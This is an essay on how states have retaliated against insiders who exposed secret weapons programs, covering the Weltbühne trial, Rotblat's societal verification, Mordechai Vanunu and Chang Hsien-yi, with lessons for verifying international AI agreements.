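# State retaliation against insiders who expose national weapons programs

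## Insiders, secret weapons programs and the means of retaliation

Since at least the 1920s, governments have hidden weapons programs from one another, and a few insiders have revealed those programs to newspapers, foreign intelligence services or international inspectors. Their own governments responded with anything from embarrassed silence to abduction, prison and execution. Researchers who design international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) now list insiders among the means of catching a state that cheats, and the weapons cases show how governments have treated such people.

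An insider here is a person who knows of a secret program through working in it, supervising it or serving the state that runs it. A covert program is one that a state hides from other states, whether or not a treaty forbids it, though someone who exposes a lawful program has a weaker claim to have exposed a wrong. The receiving party is the newspaper, government or inspectorate that gets the information. Retaliation is any harm the state does to the insider or the insider's family because of the disclosure.

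### Why outsiders need insiders

Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material and where they keep it, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) measure it. The weak point is undeclared facilities, which the agreement requires a state to report but the state has not reported. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that the older inspection system, which focused on declared sites, repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq, for example, came close to building a bomb while inspectors were visiting.

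Whenever inspectors missed a site, the program behind it was exposed or abandoned before it produced a weapon, and Baker counts no known major failure under the stronger rules that followed. But inspectors still need someone to point them to suspect sites, and they depend largely on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies, which have satellites and spies.

A satellite image of a windowless hall shows its size, its power lines and perhaps its heat, but not what people do inside or what a minister has ordered them to do. A vaccine plant can look much like a plant for growing germ weapons. Inspectors can track uranium and plutonium because they are rare and radioactive, but research leaves fainter traces, such as a computer model of an explosion or a new kind of detonator. Mian, Patton and Glaser (2017) write in *Addressing Verification in the Nuclear Ban Treaty* that information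 from scientists and technicians would matter most for detecting such research.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, make a similar case for AI, where insiders might know of facilities or operations that no outside method can detect. They also note that a state can counter this by keeping the organisation small, maintaining tight secrecy, and cutting employees off, physically or digitally, from anyone they might tell.

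An insider's account is also not proof. The insider may know only one laboratory out of forty, may want money or asylum, or may be mistaken, and the receiving party often cannot check the account without access that the state refuses. The information is probably most useful as a lead that lets inspectors request access to a particular room or interpret a photograph they already have.

### Whistleblowers, defectors and agents

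A whistleblower is an insider who reveals wrongdoing to the public, or to a body meant to act on it, without working for a foreign intelligence service. A defector leaves the country and shares what they know with another government. An agent secretly passes information to a foreign intelligence service while still in post. People can move between these roles. For example, an agent who fears arrest and flees becomes a defector.

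Legal penalties depend a good deal on who receives the secret and what the insider intended. Under Germany's current criminal code, for example, giving a state secret to a foreign power carries at least a year in prison, and up to life in especially serious cases. Letting the same secret reach the public, without intending to harm the country or help a foreign power, normally carries six months to five years.

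A whistleblower can defend the disclosure morally by pointing to a wrong and to the fact that everyone, including fellow citizens, now knows about it. An agent gives an advantage to one rival, may take money for it, and keeps deceiving colleagues every day. Yet an agent's report might stop a far more dangerous program than a whistleblower's disclosure does. The labels "whistleblower" and "agent" indicate how someone acted, and perhaps why, but they are a poor guide to whether the disclosure did any good.

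Governments have reasons to ignore the distinction between whistleblowers and spies. A secret published in a newspaper reaches the enemy too. A charge of spying also keeps attention on the accused and away from the program, whereas calling someone a whistleblower would concede that there was something to expose. The physicist Joseph Rotblat (1993), in *Societal Verification*, complained that states brand people who put humanity above national law as dissidents, traitors or spies. He cited the exile of the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov, the imprisonment of the Israeli nuclear technician Mordechai Vanunu and the execution of the Americans Julius and Ethel Rosenberg. His list also blurs the distinction, because it includes Julius Rosenberg, who did spy for the Soviet Union.

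### What a state can do that a company cannot

A company whose employee talks can dismiss, sue and blacklist that person. It has to do so under laws it did not write. A state writes the laws, runs the police and guards the border, which gives it further means:

- It defines the secret. The ministry whose program has leaked can also supply the expert who tells the judges that the facts were secret and that their release did damage.
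- It can hold the trial in private, so that the public never hears the defence and the accused cannot use the courtroom to repeat the disclosure.
- It can withdraw the passport, either while the insider still works on the program or for years after the sentence ends.
- It can reach the family. Relatives at home may lose their work or their liberty while the insider sits safely abroad.
- It can act abroad, openly by asking for extradition or secretly by abduction and murder. The country where this happens may not want a quarrel with an ally over one person.
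- It can pardon or excuse its own officers. A kidnapper whom a company hires has to fear the police at home; a kidnapper in government service may have nobody at home to fear.

In a democracy, courts and newspapers restrain some of these powers, though the case below occurred in one. Much of the effect of punishing an insider is to keep colleagues silent, since the punishment cannot make the exposed information secret again.

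### The Weltbühne case: can a treaty breach be a state secret?

Article 198 of the Versailles Treaty, which Germany signed after its defeat in the First World War, forbade it to have an air force. On 12 March 1929 the weekly magazine *Die Weltbühne*, edited by Carl von Ossietzky, printed an article on German aviation by Walter Kreiser, an aircraft designer and journalist who used a pseudonym. The BGH (1992), Germany's Federal Court of Justice, later summarised what Kreiser had disclosed. A coastal flying department of the airline Lufthansa was a disguised branch of the naval command. The army had its own equivalent at a Berlin airfield, called "Department M". Officials had moved this unit to the other side of the airfield and renamed it to avoid awkward questions from a member of parliament about what the M stood for. Each unit had thirty to forty aircraft, not all of which were always in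 Germany.

Neither man fits the definition of an insider neatly, since Kreiser wrote as an aviation expert and Ossietzky as an editor, but the case matters because of the law that came out of it.

The government took more than two years to bring the case to trial, probably because ignoring the article might lead to more leaks, while prosecuting would confirm the story shortly before an international disarmament conference. The foreign ministry stalled as the army pressed for prosecution. In November 1931 the Reichsgericht, then Germany's highest criminal court, heard the case behind closed doors, refused all nineteen defence witnesses and sentenced both men to eighteen months in prison for betraying military secrets.

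Military experts had sworn that the units were disguised military ones. The judges thought the article was dangerous because it was true. Foreign intelligence services could send agents to the right places, and foreign armies could adjust their plans. The accusation that Germany was breaking the treaty might also have unwelcome diplomatic consequences. The accused could not defend themselves by showing that the program was illegal, because the court held that facts about an illegal program could still be secret. In its view, citizens owed loyalty to their own country and had no right to denounce its breaches of international law in public. Anyone who wanted the law kept could turn only to the responsible domestic authorities.

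This last step is the weakest, because the court was sending citizens to domestic institutions that the program's managers were deceiving. Parliament had already shown an interest, and by Kreiser's account the ministry had moved and renamed a unit to keep parliament from finding out.

The judges were more understanding towards the army. According to a defence lawyer's shorthand notes, they accepted that its leaders could feel obliged to build an air force for national defence, out of a kind of necessity that overrode the law. Yet German ordinances of 1926 had made it a crime, punishable by up to three months in prison, to build military aircraft or give the military flight training that the Treaty of Versailles forbade. Ossietzky and Kreiser were each sentenced to 18 months for writing about these activities.

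Kreiser fled to France. Ossietzky served 227 days before a Christmas amnesty freed him in 1932. The Nazis arrested him again two months later. He won the Nobel Peace Prize for 1935 and died in 1938 from the effects of Gestapo custody, by which time Germany had built its air force.

Ossietzky's daughter later asked the courts to reopen the case and acquit him. A Berlin court refused in 1991, and the BGH upheld the refusal on 3 December 1992. German courts can reopen a final judgment only on a few grounds, and an error of law, however serious, is not one of them. She therefore needed new facts, and she argued that the French army had already known everything. The BGH replied that general knowledge of German rearmament was not enough, and that the French would have had to know the precise details on which the conviction rested. One historian said they did but could not produce a document. The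 only French intelligence report anyone could cite was dated six days after the article. A second historian concluded that the article had added details to what the Allies knew, which if anything helped the prosecution.

She also accused the 1931 judges of deliberately bending the law. The BGH held that she had raised this too late. It added that the accusation would have failed anyway, because the idea that an illegal program could be a lawful secret was not wholly untenable by the legal standards of the time. Some jurists of the period, including Gustav Radbruch, had rejected that idea. The BGH left the conviction standing without endorsing the 1931 doctrine.

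By then the legislature had changed the doctrine. Since 1968 the criminal code has excluded from the definition of a state secret any fact whose concealment from Germany's treaty partners violates an arms control agreement. This protects newspapers almost completely from a conviction like the one in the Weltbühne case. But a separate section punishes anyone who communicates such an illegal secret to a foreign power, if this creates a risk of serious harm to the country's external security, and the penalty is the same as for treason. An insider may therefore publish evidence of a breach but can still face a treason sentence for giving it directly to the treaty partner being deceived. Insiders who wrongly believe that a secret is illegal also risk punishment, because the law will usually not excuse their mistake unless they first sought help from a member of parliament.

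### A duty to report

The Reichsgericht had made it a civic duty to keep silent about secret weapons programs. In the early Cold War, a few advocates of disarmament proposed a duty to report them instead. *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023), the report of a Princeton workshop, traces the idea to a 1946 essay by the physicist Leo Szilard. Lewis Bohn, who wrote on the subject for the RAND Corporation, and the disarmament scholar Seymour Melman took it up in the 1950s, when it had names such as "inspection by the people" and "knowledge detection".

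Bohn wanted every party to the agreement to make it a crime under its own law to break it or to hide a violation from the inspectorate. Each government would have to publicise that law, and failure to do so would count as a major violation. Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn's plan to rewrite the United Nations Charter would have required anyone who knew of a violation to report it at once. The plan offered rewards, forbade states to penalise informants, and provided asylum for informants and their families. Szilard suggested a tax-free reward of a million dollars, which the accused government would pay and would get back if the information proved false.

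Rotblat revived the idea after the Cold War and called it "societal verification". He argued that catching 90 to 95 per cent of cheating is good enough for ordinary weapons, but that in a world that had abolished nuclear weapons, even a few hidden bombs would allow blackmail. He thought technology alone could not detect the rest, but people might, since a bomb program needs many specialists and an investigation can start from a handful of reports. He wanted treaties to require national laws making reporting a right and a duty, so that it would no longer count as treason. He also wanted scientists' organisations to notice when colleagues changed jobs or stopped publishing without explanation.

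Rotblat's main evidence that people would report secret bomb-making was a 1958 opinion poll in six countries. The results are encouraging, but I would not rely on them. Majorities in all six countries favoured a duty to report, and at least half of those questioned said they would do so themselves. Among scientists and engineers, 84 per cent were willing, compared with 69 per cent of everyone else.

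Scientists and engineers made up only about 1.5 per cent of the samples, all six countries were democracies, and no respondent risked losing a passport or a brother's job by saying yes.

Rotblat knew that dictatorships were the hard case and used Saddam Hussein's Iraq to test his proposal. If Iraq refused to join the treaty, other states would assume the worst and impose sanctions. If it joined, it would have to accept monitoring offices on its soil, where citizens could report. The reasoning about sanctions is sensible, but the reasoning about monitoring offices assumes that a police state that signs the treaty will let people visit the offices and go home afterwards. To deal with hoaxes, Rotblat would have inspectors disregard anonymous reports, which makes the problem worse because an insider under such a regime has every reason to withhold a name. Wasil and colleagues, writing about AI,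 recommend secure anonymous channels instead.

Treaties have mostly not included a duty on citizens to report secret weapons programs. In 1993 Rotblat found it surprising that nobody had yet written such a duty into law. It did enter a model convention on nuclear weapons that the United Nations circulated in 2008. *Supporting Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* (2015) summarises the draft as including citizen reporting and protection for whistleblowers. The draft would also let the treaty's secretariat raise doubts based on confidential sources, but only after it had failed to resolve them with the state concerned. Those consultations might help the state identify the source. The model convention is not binding. When states negotiated the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in 2017, Mian and colleagues proposed a "Rotblat clause" with reporting mechanisms and protections,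 but the negotiators did not agree to it.

The part of Rotblat's idea that needs no insiders has grown since he wrote. Bansak (2012) quoted Rose Gottemoeller, then a senior American arms control official, on how sensors in citizens' phones might help detect violations. Private groups, mostly in Western countries, now study commercial satellite images for signs of nuclear activity. This work is useful, but the images do not show what happens inside buildings.

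If a treaty gives insiders no protected way to reach inspectors, their information tends to arrive through a foreign intelligence agency, and their own government regards anyone who deals with such an agency as a spy. Proposed AI agreements include whistleblower articles intended to create a protected channel.

What insiders have done is a better guide to whether people would use it than what people told pollsters. To compare insiders' cases, we can ask what the insider revealed and whether the receiving party already knew it, who received it, what happened to the insider, and whether the state ended, moved or continued the program. The next insider will have in mind what happened to the last one.

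## Mordechai Vanunu and Israel's nuclear weapons

Israel started its nuclear weapons program in the 1950s and built a reactor, with French help, near the desert town of Dimona. Its governments have never confirmed or denied having nuclear weapons. Israel has not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the IAEA has no mandate to inspect Dimona. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who had worked there for nine years, gave a British newspaper photographs and production figures from inside the plant. Israeli agents abducted him before the newspaper published the story, and a court sent him to prison for 18 years. As of 2026, Israel still bars him from leaving the country.

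Much of the Israeli public already believed the country had nuclear weapons before Vanunu's disclosures. MERIP's *Recipe for an Israeli Nuclear Arsenal* (1986) cited a poll from ten years earlier in which 62 per cent of Israelis believed their country had the bomb, only 4 per cent believed it had none, and 77 per cent thought it should have it. Vanunu therefore mostly revealed how many weapons there were and how advanced they had become, to a public that largely approved of them.

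### A technician on the night shift

Vanunu started work at the Dimona nuclear centre in November 1976. He worked in Machon 2, an underground plant next to the reactor that extracted plutonium by dissolving used reactor fuel. He turned against government policy during the 1982 war in Lebanon, and he campaigned for the rights of Arab Israelis while studying part-time at the university in Beersheba. According to *40 years later* (Hall, 2026), an article for a doctors' movement against nuclear weapons, Dimona's security office questioned him three times in 1984. The centre laid him off early in 1985, but his trade union got him his job back. He returned to the most secret part of the site even though the security staff had rightly singled him out.

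By then he was already collecting material. The Supreme Court of Israel (2004), in a judgment that sets out the state's account of the affair, wrote that he had decided to do this about two years before he left. During night shifts he went into departments he had no right to enter, looked for secret papers and photographed them, including some he did not understand. On two consecutive nights in September 1985, he took nearly sixty colour photographs inside the plant.

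He left the job that October. The court wrote that he resigned, and that finding his name on an earlier list of layoffs had deepened his hostility to the centre and the state. The Sunday Times, which he later approached, reported that the centre had laid him off along with 180 others.

In January 1986 Vanunu left Israel with his notes and photographs and travelled through Asia to Sydney, where he converted to Christianity. Oscar Guerrero, a freelance journalist he met there, persuaded him to sell his story and put him in touch with Peter Hounam, a Sunday Times reporter. Hounam later wrote, in Eurozine's *Mordechai Vanunu*, that Vanunu was alarmed that Israel had so many sophisticated weapons and that neither the public nor parliament knew about them. Hounam doubted that Vanunu would have spoken out over a few bombs. Amnesty International (2016) recorded that the physicist Frank Barnaby, who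 questioned Vanunu for the newspaper, thought he "seemed to be acting ideologically".

Vanunu was a whistleblower rather than an agent because he took his material to the press, not to a foreign government. He objected that Israel, a democracy, had built a large arsenal without telling its citizens, though it had broken no treaty by building the weapons.

### How much plutonium?

Some of the photographs showed a control room and mock-ups of bomb components. The newspaper asked Barnaby, who had once worked at the British weapons laboratory at Aldermaston, to look for scientific flaws in Vanunu's story. It also sent the photographs and a transcript to Theodore Taylor, a former designer of American bombs. Barnaby found that Vanunu knew the techniques in the detail one would expect of someone who had worked with them. Taylor concluded that Israel had been a full nuclear weapons state for at least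 a decade.

To estimate the number of warheads, the experts needed to know how much plutonium the plant made. Vanunu said that it produced nine "buttons" of plutonium metal a week, each weighing 130 grams, and that it shut for maintenance from July through October. That leaves 242 working days, or about 34.6 weeks:

9 buttons × 0.13 kg × 34.6 weeks ≈ 40 kg a year

The Sunday Times' *Revealed* (1986) put Dimona's output at 40 kg of plutonium a year and called it enough for ten bombs, or 4 kg each. Scientists whom the paper consulted calculated that Israel had assembled 100 to 200 weapons, about ten times the previous estimate. Ten to twenty years of production at that rate would give the same range. Dimona's official power of 26 megawatts was too low to produce so much plutonium, so the paper supposed that Israel had raised the power to about 150 megawatts and disguised the extra cooling.

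Another number from the same interviews gives a much lower answer. Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin (2021), in *Plutonium and Tritium Production in Israel's Dimona Reactor, 1964–2020*, used what Vanunu had said about the liquid passing through one stage of the plant. Each litre carried between 0.17 and 0.18 grams of plutonium, and 20.9 litres an hour went through, day and night. With the middle of that range, the sum is:

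0.175 g × 20.9 litres × 24 hours × 242 days ≈ 21 kg a year

They think the 40 kg figure is most likely wrong, because the reactor would have needed more uranium and more power than its original design could plausibly allow. They explain the discrepancy by arguing that some of the buttons contained old plutonium, which the plant was recasting for newer weapons. A technician could not have told the difference. If that is right, Vanunu counted the buttons correctly but still misled everyone about production, an easy mistake for an honest insider who sees only part of a process.

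The lower figure is also uncertain. Vanunu also mentioned flows of up to 35 litres an hour, which would bring the total back to about 36 kg. The reactor would have had to run at about 86 megawatts to make even 20 kg of plutonium a year alongside the tritium Vanunu described, but its cooling towers look the same in satellite images from 1971 and 2021. Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin had to assume that Israel improved the cooling in ways the images do not show.

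Their estimates up to 1986 total 390 kg, enough for roughly 80 to 100 weapons at 4 or 5 kg each, which is around the bottom of the newspaper's range. For the end of 2020 they estimate 830 kg, give or take 100, enough for 150 to 190 warheads if Israel had used all of it. They contrast this with independent estimates of 80 to 85 actual weapons. In 2015 the analyst David Albright estimated 660 kg, give or take 150, and 115 weapons, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Study estimates Israel's nuclear weapon count stands at 115*. The 200 warheads at the top of the 1986 range now look much too high.

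Vanunu's evidence about the type of weapon has held up better. He described equipment for separating lithium-6 and making tritium from it. A little tritium inside a fission bomb makes the explosion larger or lets the designer use less plutonium, so a country that makes tritium has probably moved beyond first-generation bombs. The Sunday Times wrote that Israel had "almost certainly" begun making thermonuclear weapons, which can destroy a city, but Vanunu had worked on materials and gave no specific evidence of a complete thermonuclear weapon. He also reported that Israel was enriching uranium with lasers and centrifuges in areas he could not enter. No public evidence has confirmed a production plant.

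### The danger before publication

Hounam questioned Vanunu in Sydney for nearly two weeks, then flew with him to London on 10 September 1986, where the paper spent almost three more weeks checking his story. It had reason to be careful, because it had recently published Hitler diaries that turned out to be forged. Besides consulting the physicists, it sent a reporter to Israel to find people who knew Vanunu, and it put questions to the Israeli embassy. The embassy's confirmation that he had worked at the centre helped the story, but the Israeli government also learned from the questions that publication was close.

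Israel knew before Vanunu reached London that he was talking to a British newspaper. On 7 September two men who said they were from Shin Bet, the domestic security service, visited his brother in Beersheba and told him about it. Amnesty International UK says that Vanunu, frustrated by the delay, also approached a tabloid, the Sunday Mirror, and mentions a later allegation that its owner, Robert Maxwell, tipped off Mossad, the foreign intelligence service. Even if the allegation is true, the tip would have added little to what Israel already knew. The weeks of checking gave Mossad time to plan and act on that knowledge.

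The Israeli government did not want to seize Vanunu in Britain because it feared damaging relations with Margaret Thatcher's government, according to The Irish Times' *Nuclear whistleblower Vanunu denied permission to leave Israel*. He therefore had to leave Britain by choice. The Sunday Times had hidden him in a country lodge, but he grew bored and asked to go back to London. Irritated with his minders, he began to take walks alone. In Leicester Square he met a woman who called herself Cindy and said she was an American tourist. They went out two or three times, and she suggested a holiday in Italy.

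On 30 September they flew to Rome. She took him to an apartment where men were waiting. They forced him to the floor, handcuffed him and injected him with a sedative. That night Mossad agents put him on a boat off La Spezia, bound for Israel.

The newspaper's editors met on Saturday 4 October to decide whether to publish the next day. Hounam recalls in *Mordechai Vanunu*, an account on his own website, that department heads argued for delaying or dropping the story. Their only witness had vanished, and the paper's senior political columnist thought it was probably a hoax. Hounam replied that the disappearance made the story stronger, since somebody had probably kidnapped Vanunu. The editor, Andrew Neil, overruled the doubters, and the story ran on 5 October while Vanunu was still at sea.

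The abduction could not recover the information, because the newspaper already had the photographs, the transcripts and the physicists' opinions, but it came close to stopping publication. If Mossad had caught Vanunu in Sydney, before Barnaby questioned him, the editors who wanted to drop the story would have had a much stronger case.

An insider is in most danger when the state knows about the disclosure and the public does not. Publishing quickly shortens that period but leaves less time to check for a hoax, and a newspaper has no police to guard its source while it checks.

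### A closed trial and eleven years alone

Israel first denied to the British authorities that it was holding Vanunu and admitted it only in November. As guards drove him to court, he pressed his palm to the van window to show photographers where he had written that he had been "hijacked" in Rome, with the date, the hour and his flight number. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) reported that in December the Israeli military censor asked the police to investigate a British journalist as the source of a story that agents had kidnapped Vanunu in Rome.

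Vanunu's trial opened in Jerusalem in August 1987 and, like Ossietzky's, was held behind closed doors. Hounam, testifying for the defence, told the judges that Vanunu had not sold secrets to a foreign power or spied for one, but had put the facts before everyone, including Israelis. He also argued that the story had not weakened Israel and might have strengthened it. When Hounam confirmed that he knew of Vanunu's conversion to Christianity, the prosecution replied that he must then have known that Vanunu had turned against his family and his country.

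Hounam's argument about strength has some merit, since an enemy who learns of a hundred warheads has an extra reason to be cautious. But besides the warhead count, Vanunu handed over flow rates and process details. The newspaper needed these to check that he was genuine, and they are also the part of his material that would most help another country build a plutonium plant.

The judges convicted Vanunu of aiding the enemy in its war against Israel, and of collecting and passing on secret information with the aim of harming the state's security. On 27 March 1988 they sentenced him to 18 years. The Supreme Court later dismissed his appeal.

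Vanunu spent more than eleven years in solitary confinement, until March 1998. Hounam wrote in Eurozine that no daylight reached Vanunu's cell for the first 30 months, and that a fluorescent lamp stayed on around the clock. His letters showed his mind beginning to fail. Amnesty International called the conditions cruel, inhuman or degrading. Hall reports that an Israeli member of parliament said the security services, not a court, had ordered his isolation.

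### Restrictions after the sentence

On 19 April 2004, two days before Vanunu's release, the authorities issued two further orders. The interior minister banned him from leaving Israel for a year. The army's Home Front Command put him under police supervision for six months, using emergency regulations dating from British rule in 1945. He had to tell the police where he would sleep. He could not go within 500 metres of an airport, marina or border crossing, enter a foreign embassy, communicate with foreigners by any means or join an internet chatroom. Officials had also considered detaining him without trial, but rejected that as too severe after so long in prison.

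Vanunu asked Israel's Supreme Court to cancel the orders. He argued that he had told the newspaper everything in 1986, and Barnaby supported him with a written opinion. The court rejected the petition in July 2004. It based much of its reasoning on what he had written in prison. In one letter he promised that once free he would publish "all the secrets" he had about Israel's nuclear weapons. In others he offered to work for foreign espionage agencies and said he hoped to testify to the IAEA in Vienna.

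Shortly before Vanunu's release, the authorities had also found notebooks in his cell in which he had reconstructed the plant's installations and processes from memory, with many diagrams, and translated the Hebrew parts into English. His lawyers said he did this to keep his memory sharp in isolation. The judges called that explanation strange, which seems fair.

Vanunu's wish to reveal more was well documented in 2004, but it is much harder to judge whether he had anything harmful left to reveal. In closed session, government experts told the judges that the notebooks contained secrets he had not given the newspaper and nobody had ever published. Neither Vanunu nor his lawyers were present, though the lawyers had agreed to this. The experts may have been right. The information was old, but plans can stay sensitive for as long as the plant keeps running.

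The trouble with the court's test is that it has no natural end. Vanunu cannot prove that he has forgotten something, and he cannot contest evidence he is not allowed to see. Uri Avnery, an Israeli peace activist who supported him, wrote in ColdType that a government lawyer had conceded that the same arguments would apply in five or ten years. They did. The authorities have renewed the restrictions again and again, and Vanunu has repeatedly broken them:

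- In 2007 a court convicted him of speaking to foreigners and trying to attend Christmas Mass in Bethlehem. He served three months in 2010, including eleven weeks in solitary confinement, which the prison authorities said was to protect him from other inmates.
- In December 2013 the High Court ruled that the restrictions were preventive and not punitive. It relied on secret material again, as Bob, in *High Court*, reported for The Jerusalem Post. Vanunu's lawyer, Avigdor Feldman, pointed out that his client could have leaked secrets remotely at any time and had not done so.
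- About a year later the court approved a concession. Vanunu could talk to a foreigner without permission if the conversation was unplanned, face to face, in a public place, no longer than 30 minutes and never repeated. +972 Magazine's *High Court* reported that he declined the concession, since he would have had to time every chat and then ignore the person for good.
- In 2016 prosecutors charged him over a meeting with two Americans three years earlier and a television interview, which the channel said the military censor had approved. In 2017 a court gave him a suspended sentence and community service.
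- In December 2019 the High Court again refused to let him leave. It found that he still had dangerous secrets and still wanted to reveal them, but urged the state to look for ways to ease his conditions.

The state has consistently told the courts that it restricts Vanunu to prevent a future crime. But Ilan Lerman, a former intelligence colonel, told The Washington Times (2004) that the restrictions were "not revenge as such" and that the security services needed to deter further whistleblowing. Vanunu's lawyers had told the Supreme Court that deterrence was one of the real aims. If so, what he remembers hardly matters, because restricting him warns his former colleagues even if he has nothing left to tell.

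Amnesty International called the restrictions "purely vindictive" and argued that they breach the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which forbids punishing a person twice for the same offence. It also argued that his information was decades old and already public. That argument does not fully address the state's case, which concerns information he never gave the newspaper.

Human Rights Watch objected that the state can prosecute Vanunu if he breaks his duty of secrecy, but may not punish him in advance for an offence he has not committed. This objection holds whatever he knows. The judges answered that Israel could not control what he did once he was abroad. Their answer sits uneasily with the fact that Israeli agents had already brought him back from Rome, although bringing him back again would not undo the disclosure of any secrets he had revealed by then.

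In a 2015 letter to the Israeli government, Charles Ferguson, president of the Federation of American Scientists, and the physicist Frank von Hippel accepted that Vanunu had broken Israeli law but asked Israel to let him emigrate because he had served his sentence. The federation's *Israel Should Allow Vanunu to Emigrate* quotes the letter.

In July 2024 Vanunu wrote on Twitter that the authorities had renewed all the restrictions for another year and that he would post again only when he was free. The account has since disappeared. The Online Citizen's *The man who told the truth the world already knew* (May 2026) reported that he still could not leave Israel. He is 74, and his wife, whom he married in Jerusalem in 2015, is a professor in Norway.

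### What the disclosure changed

JTA's *Peres* (1986) reported that on the day the story appeared, Prime Minister Shimon Peres told his cabinet that Israel would not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the region. Israeli governments had used the same wording for years. Hounam argued that an open admission would have triggered an American law restricting military aid to countries that acquired nuclear weapons illicitly.

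The reactor was still running in February 2021, and Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin estimate that Israel has made more than half of its plutonium since Vanunu left Dimona.

No allied government penalized Israel for the weapons or the kidnapping. Italy opened an investigation into whether Israel had violated its sovereignty, and Israel promised "clarifications". Hounam wrote in 2004 that neither Britain nor Italy had done anything in response. Norway rejected Vanunu's asylum request that year, partly out of concern for its relations with Israel. In 2017 it offered to let him live in Oslo with his wife, but Israel refused to let him leave.

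Vanunu's disclosures did change public knowledge of the arsenal. Earlier reports had not come from an identifiable source, but Vanunu gave his name and supplied photographs and figures that scientists could check. The Institute for Science and International Security (2015) called his revelations the public's only detailed glimpse of how Israel separates plutonium. Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin, writing 35 years after the story, had no newer information about how the reactor runs. His treatment may have frightened later insiders into silence, but tighter security or agreement with the program could explain the silence just as well.

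Inspectors could not have acted on even a perfect disclosure, because Israel was outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the governments with influence over Israel chose not to press it. By contrast, Chang Hsien-yi informed on Taiwan's nuclear program to a government that was willing to act.

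## Chang Hsien-yi and Taiwan's nuclear program

Chang Hsien-yi was an army colonel and deputy director of Taiwan's Institute of Nuclear Energy Research (INER). In the mid-1980s he passed the institute's secrets to the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). The agency brought him and his family to the United States in January 1988, and within months American specialists were dismantling the weapons program. Taiwan issued an arrest warrant for him, which expired in 2000.

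Unlike Israel, Taiwan had promised not to build nuclear weapons when it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. After Beijing took over China's seat at the United Nations in 1971, Taiwan remained under inspection through a three-way agreement with the United States and the IAEA, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Chang therefore had a stronger claim than Vanunu to have exposed a broken commitment.

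### A bomb on demand

China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964. Two years later Taiwan's president, Chiang Kai-shek, started a secret project to prepare to build one. The project was to get its plutonium from a 40-megawatt research reactor that Canada supplied and Taiwan's Institute of Nuclear Energy Research (INER) ran from 1973. The Federation of American Scientists notes that India used the same model to make plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test. INER was officially civilian, but it stood inside the security perimeter of a military research institute.

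*Taiwan's Former Nuclear Weapons Program*, a 2018 history by David Albright and Andrea Stricker of the Institute for Science and International Security, describes Taiwan's attempt to be able to make bombs "on demand" rather than stockpile them. In 1985 General Hau Pei-tsun, the head of the armed forces, ordered the scientists to get within three to six months of a weapon, about as long as his planners thought Taiwan could hold out against a Chinese attack. The island was too small for an underground test, so the scientists relied on computer simulations and experiments with high explosives. A fighter aircraft would have carried the bomb inside a modified fuel tank.

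INER had a civilian explanation for much of this work. The program also needed a plant to separate plutonium from the reactor's spent fuel, and Taiwan was secretly building one.

### Recruitment

Chang joined the project in 1967 as an army captain, and his superiors sent him to Tennessee to study nuclear science. According to Cheung's 2025 CNN interview, *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*, Chang and his fellow students understood that they were there to learn weapons skills, though nobody had put it in writing. In 1969 or 1970, a man who said he worked for a nuclear power company phoned Chang and invited him to lunch. Chang declined, and learned only years later that the caller was from the CIA. He returned to Taiwan in 1977 and led development of computer codes to simulate nuclear explosions.

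The CIA approached him again during a trip to the United States in 1980, and this time he agreed to talk. The Americans gave him a lie-detector test to check that he was not a double agent. He did occasional tasks for them before becoming a regular informant in 1984. Every few months he met a case officer he knew as "Mark" in safe houses around Taipei. Mark asked him to check intelligence the CIA already had, describe INER's recent projects and photograph sensitive documents.

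Chang has given several reasons for agreeing. He believed China's threat to use force if Taiwan acquired the bomb, and he did not want Chinese people on the two sides of the strait to kill each other. He also feared that ambitious politicians at home would use the weapons. In the BBC's *The man who helped prevent a nuclear crisis* (2017), he said the 1986 Chernobyl accident had made him question the program, but he had become an informant two years earlier, so it can only have strengthened his decision. He told the BBC that the most important reason was the Americans' effort to assure him of his safety.

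Chang was an agent and then a defector, whereas Vanunu was a public whistleblower, so comparisons between them are limited. The CIA sought Chang out, spent more than a decade trying to recruit him, and had strong reasons to keep him alive. His case is therefore weak evidence of what would happen to an insider who spoke out unaided, or of how often insiders come forward on their own.

### The escape

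By the end of 1987, American officials thought Chang's information was specific enough for Taiwanese intelligence to identify him. Farley (2019) writes in *Taiwan’s 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability* that the Americans got him out of Taiwan partly because prosecuting him would have embarrassed both governments.

Chang sent his wife, Betty, and their three children to Japan on 8 January 1988, for what she thought was a holiday with a trip to Tokyo Disneyland. Chang, who as a military official needed permission to leave Taiwan, flew to the United States the next day on a false passport from the CIA. In Tokyo a woman handed Betty a letter in which Chang told her that she would never go back to Taiwan. Until then she had known nothing of his work for the CIA. The family met him at the airport in Seattle and moved into a safe house in Virginia, because the Americans feared that Taiwanese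 agents or extremists would try to kill him.

That March, Taipei newspapers reported that Chang might have taken confidential blueprints with him, according to the Los Angeles Times. Chang says he carried no documents. The dispute matters less than it seems, because he had already been photographing papers for the CIA for years.

### How the United States resettles defectors

A provision of the CIA Act of 1949, now section 3508 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, allows the United States to admit people like Chang for permanent residence. The CIA director, the attorney general and the head of the immigration service must jointly find that the admission serves national security or is essential to U.S. intelligence work. The ordinary grounds for refusing an immigrant do not apply, and the person's immediate family can be admitted too.

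The law caps these admissions at 100 people a fiscal year, and family members count towards the total. If every defector brought a spouse and three children, as Chang did, the cap would cover only 20 defectors a year. In a memo about the original bill, the CIA said it was interested in only "a very limited number" of people. Joseph Augustyn, who ran the agency's resettlement centre from 1999 to 2001, told The Washington Times (2021) that several hundred cases were open. According to the newspaper, the CIA had probably never reached the cap.

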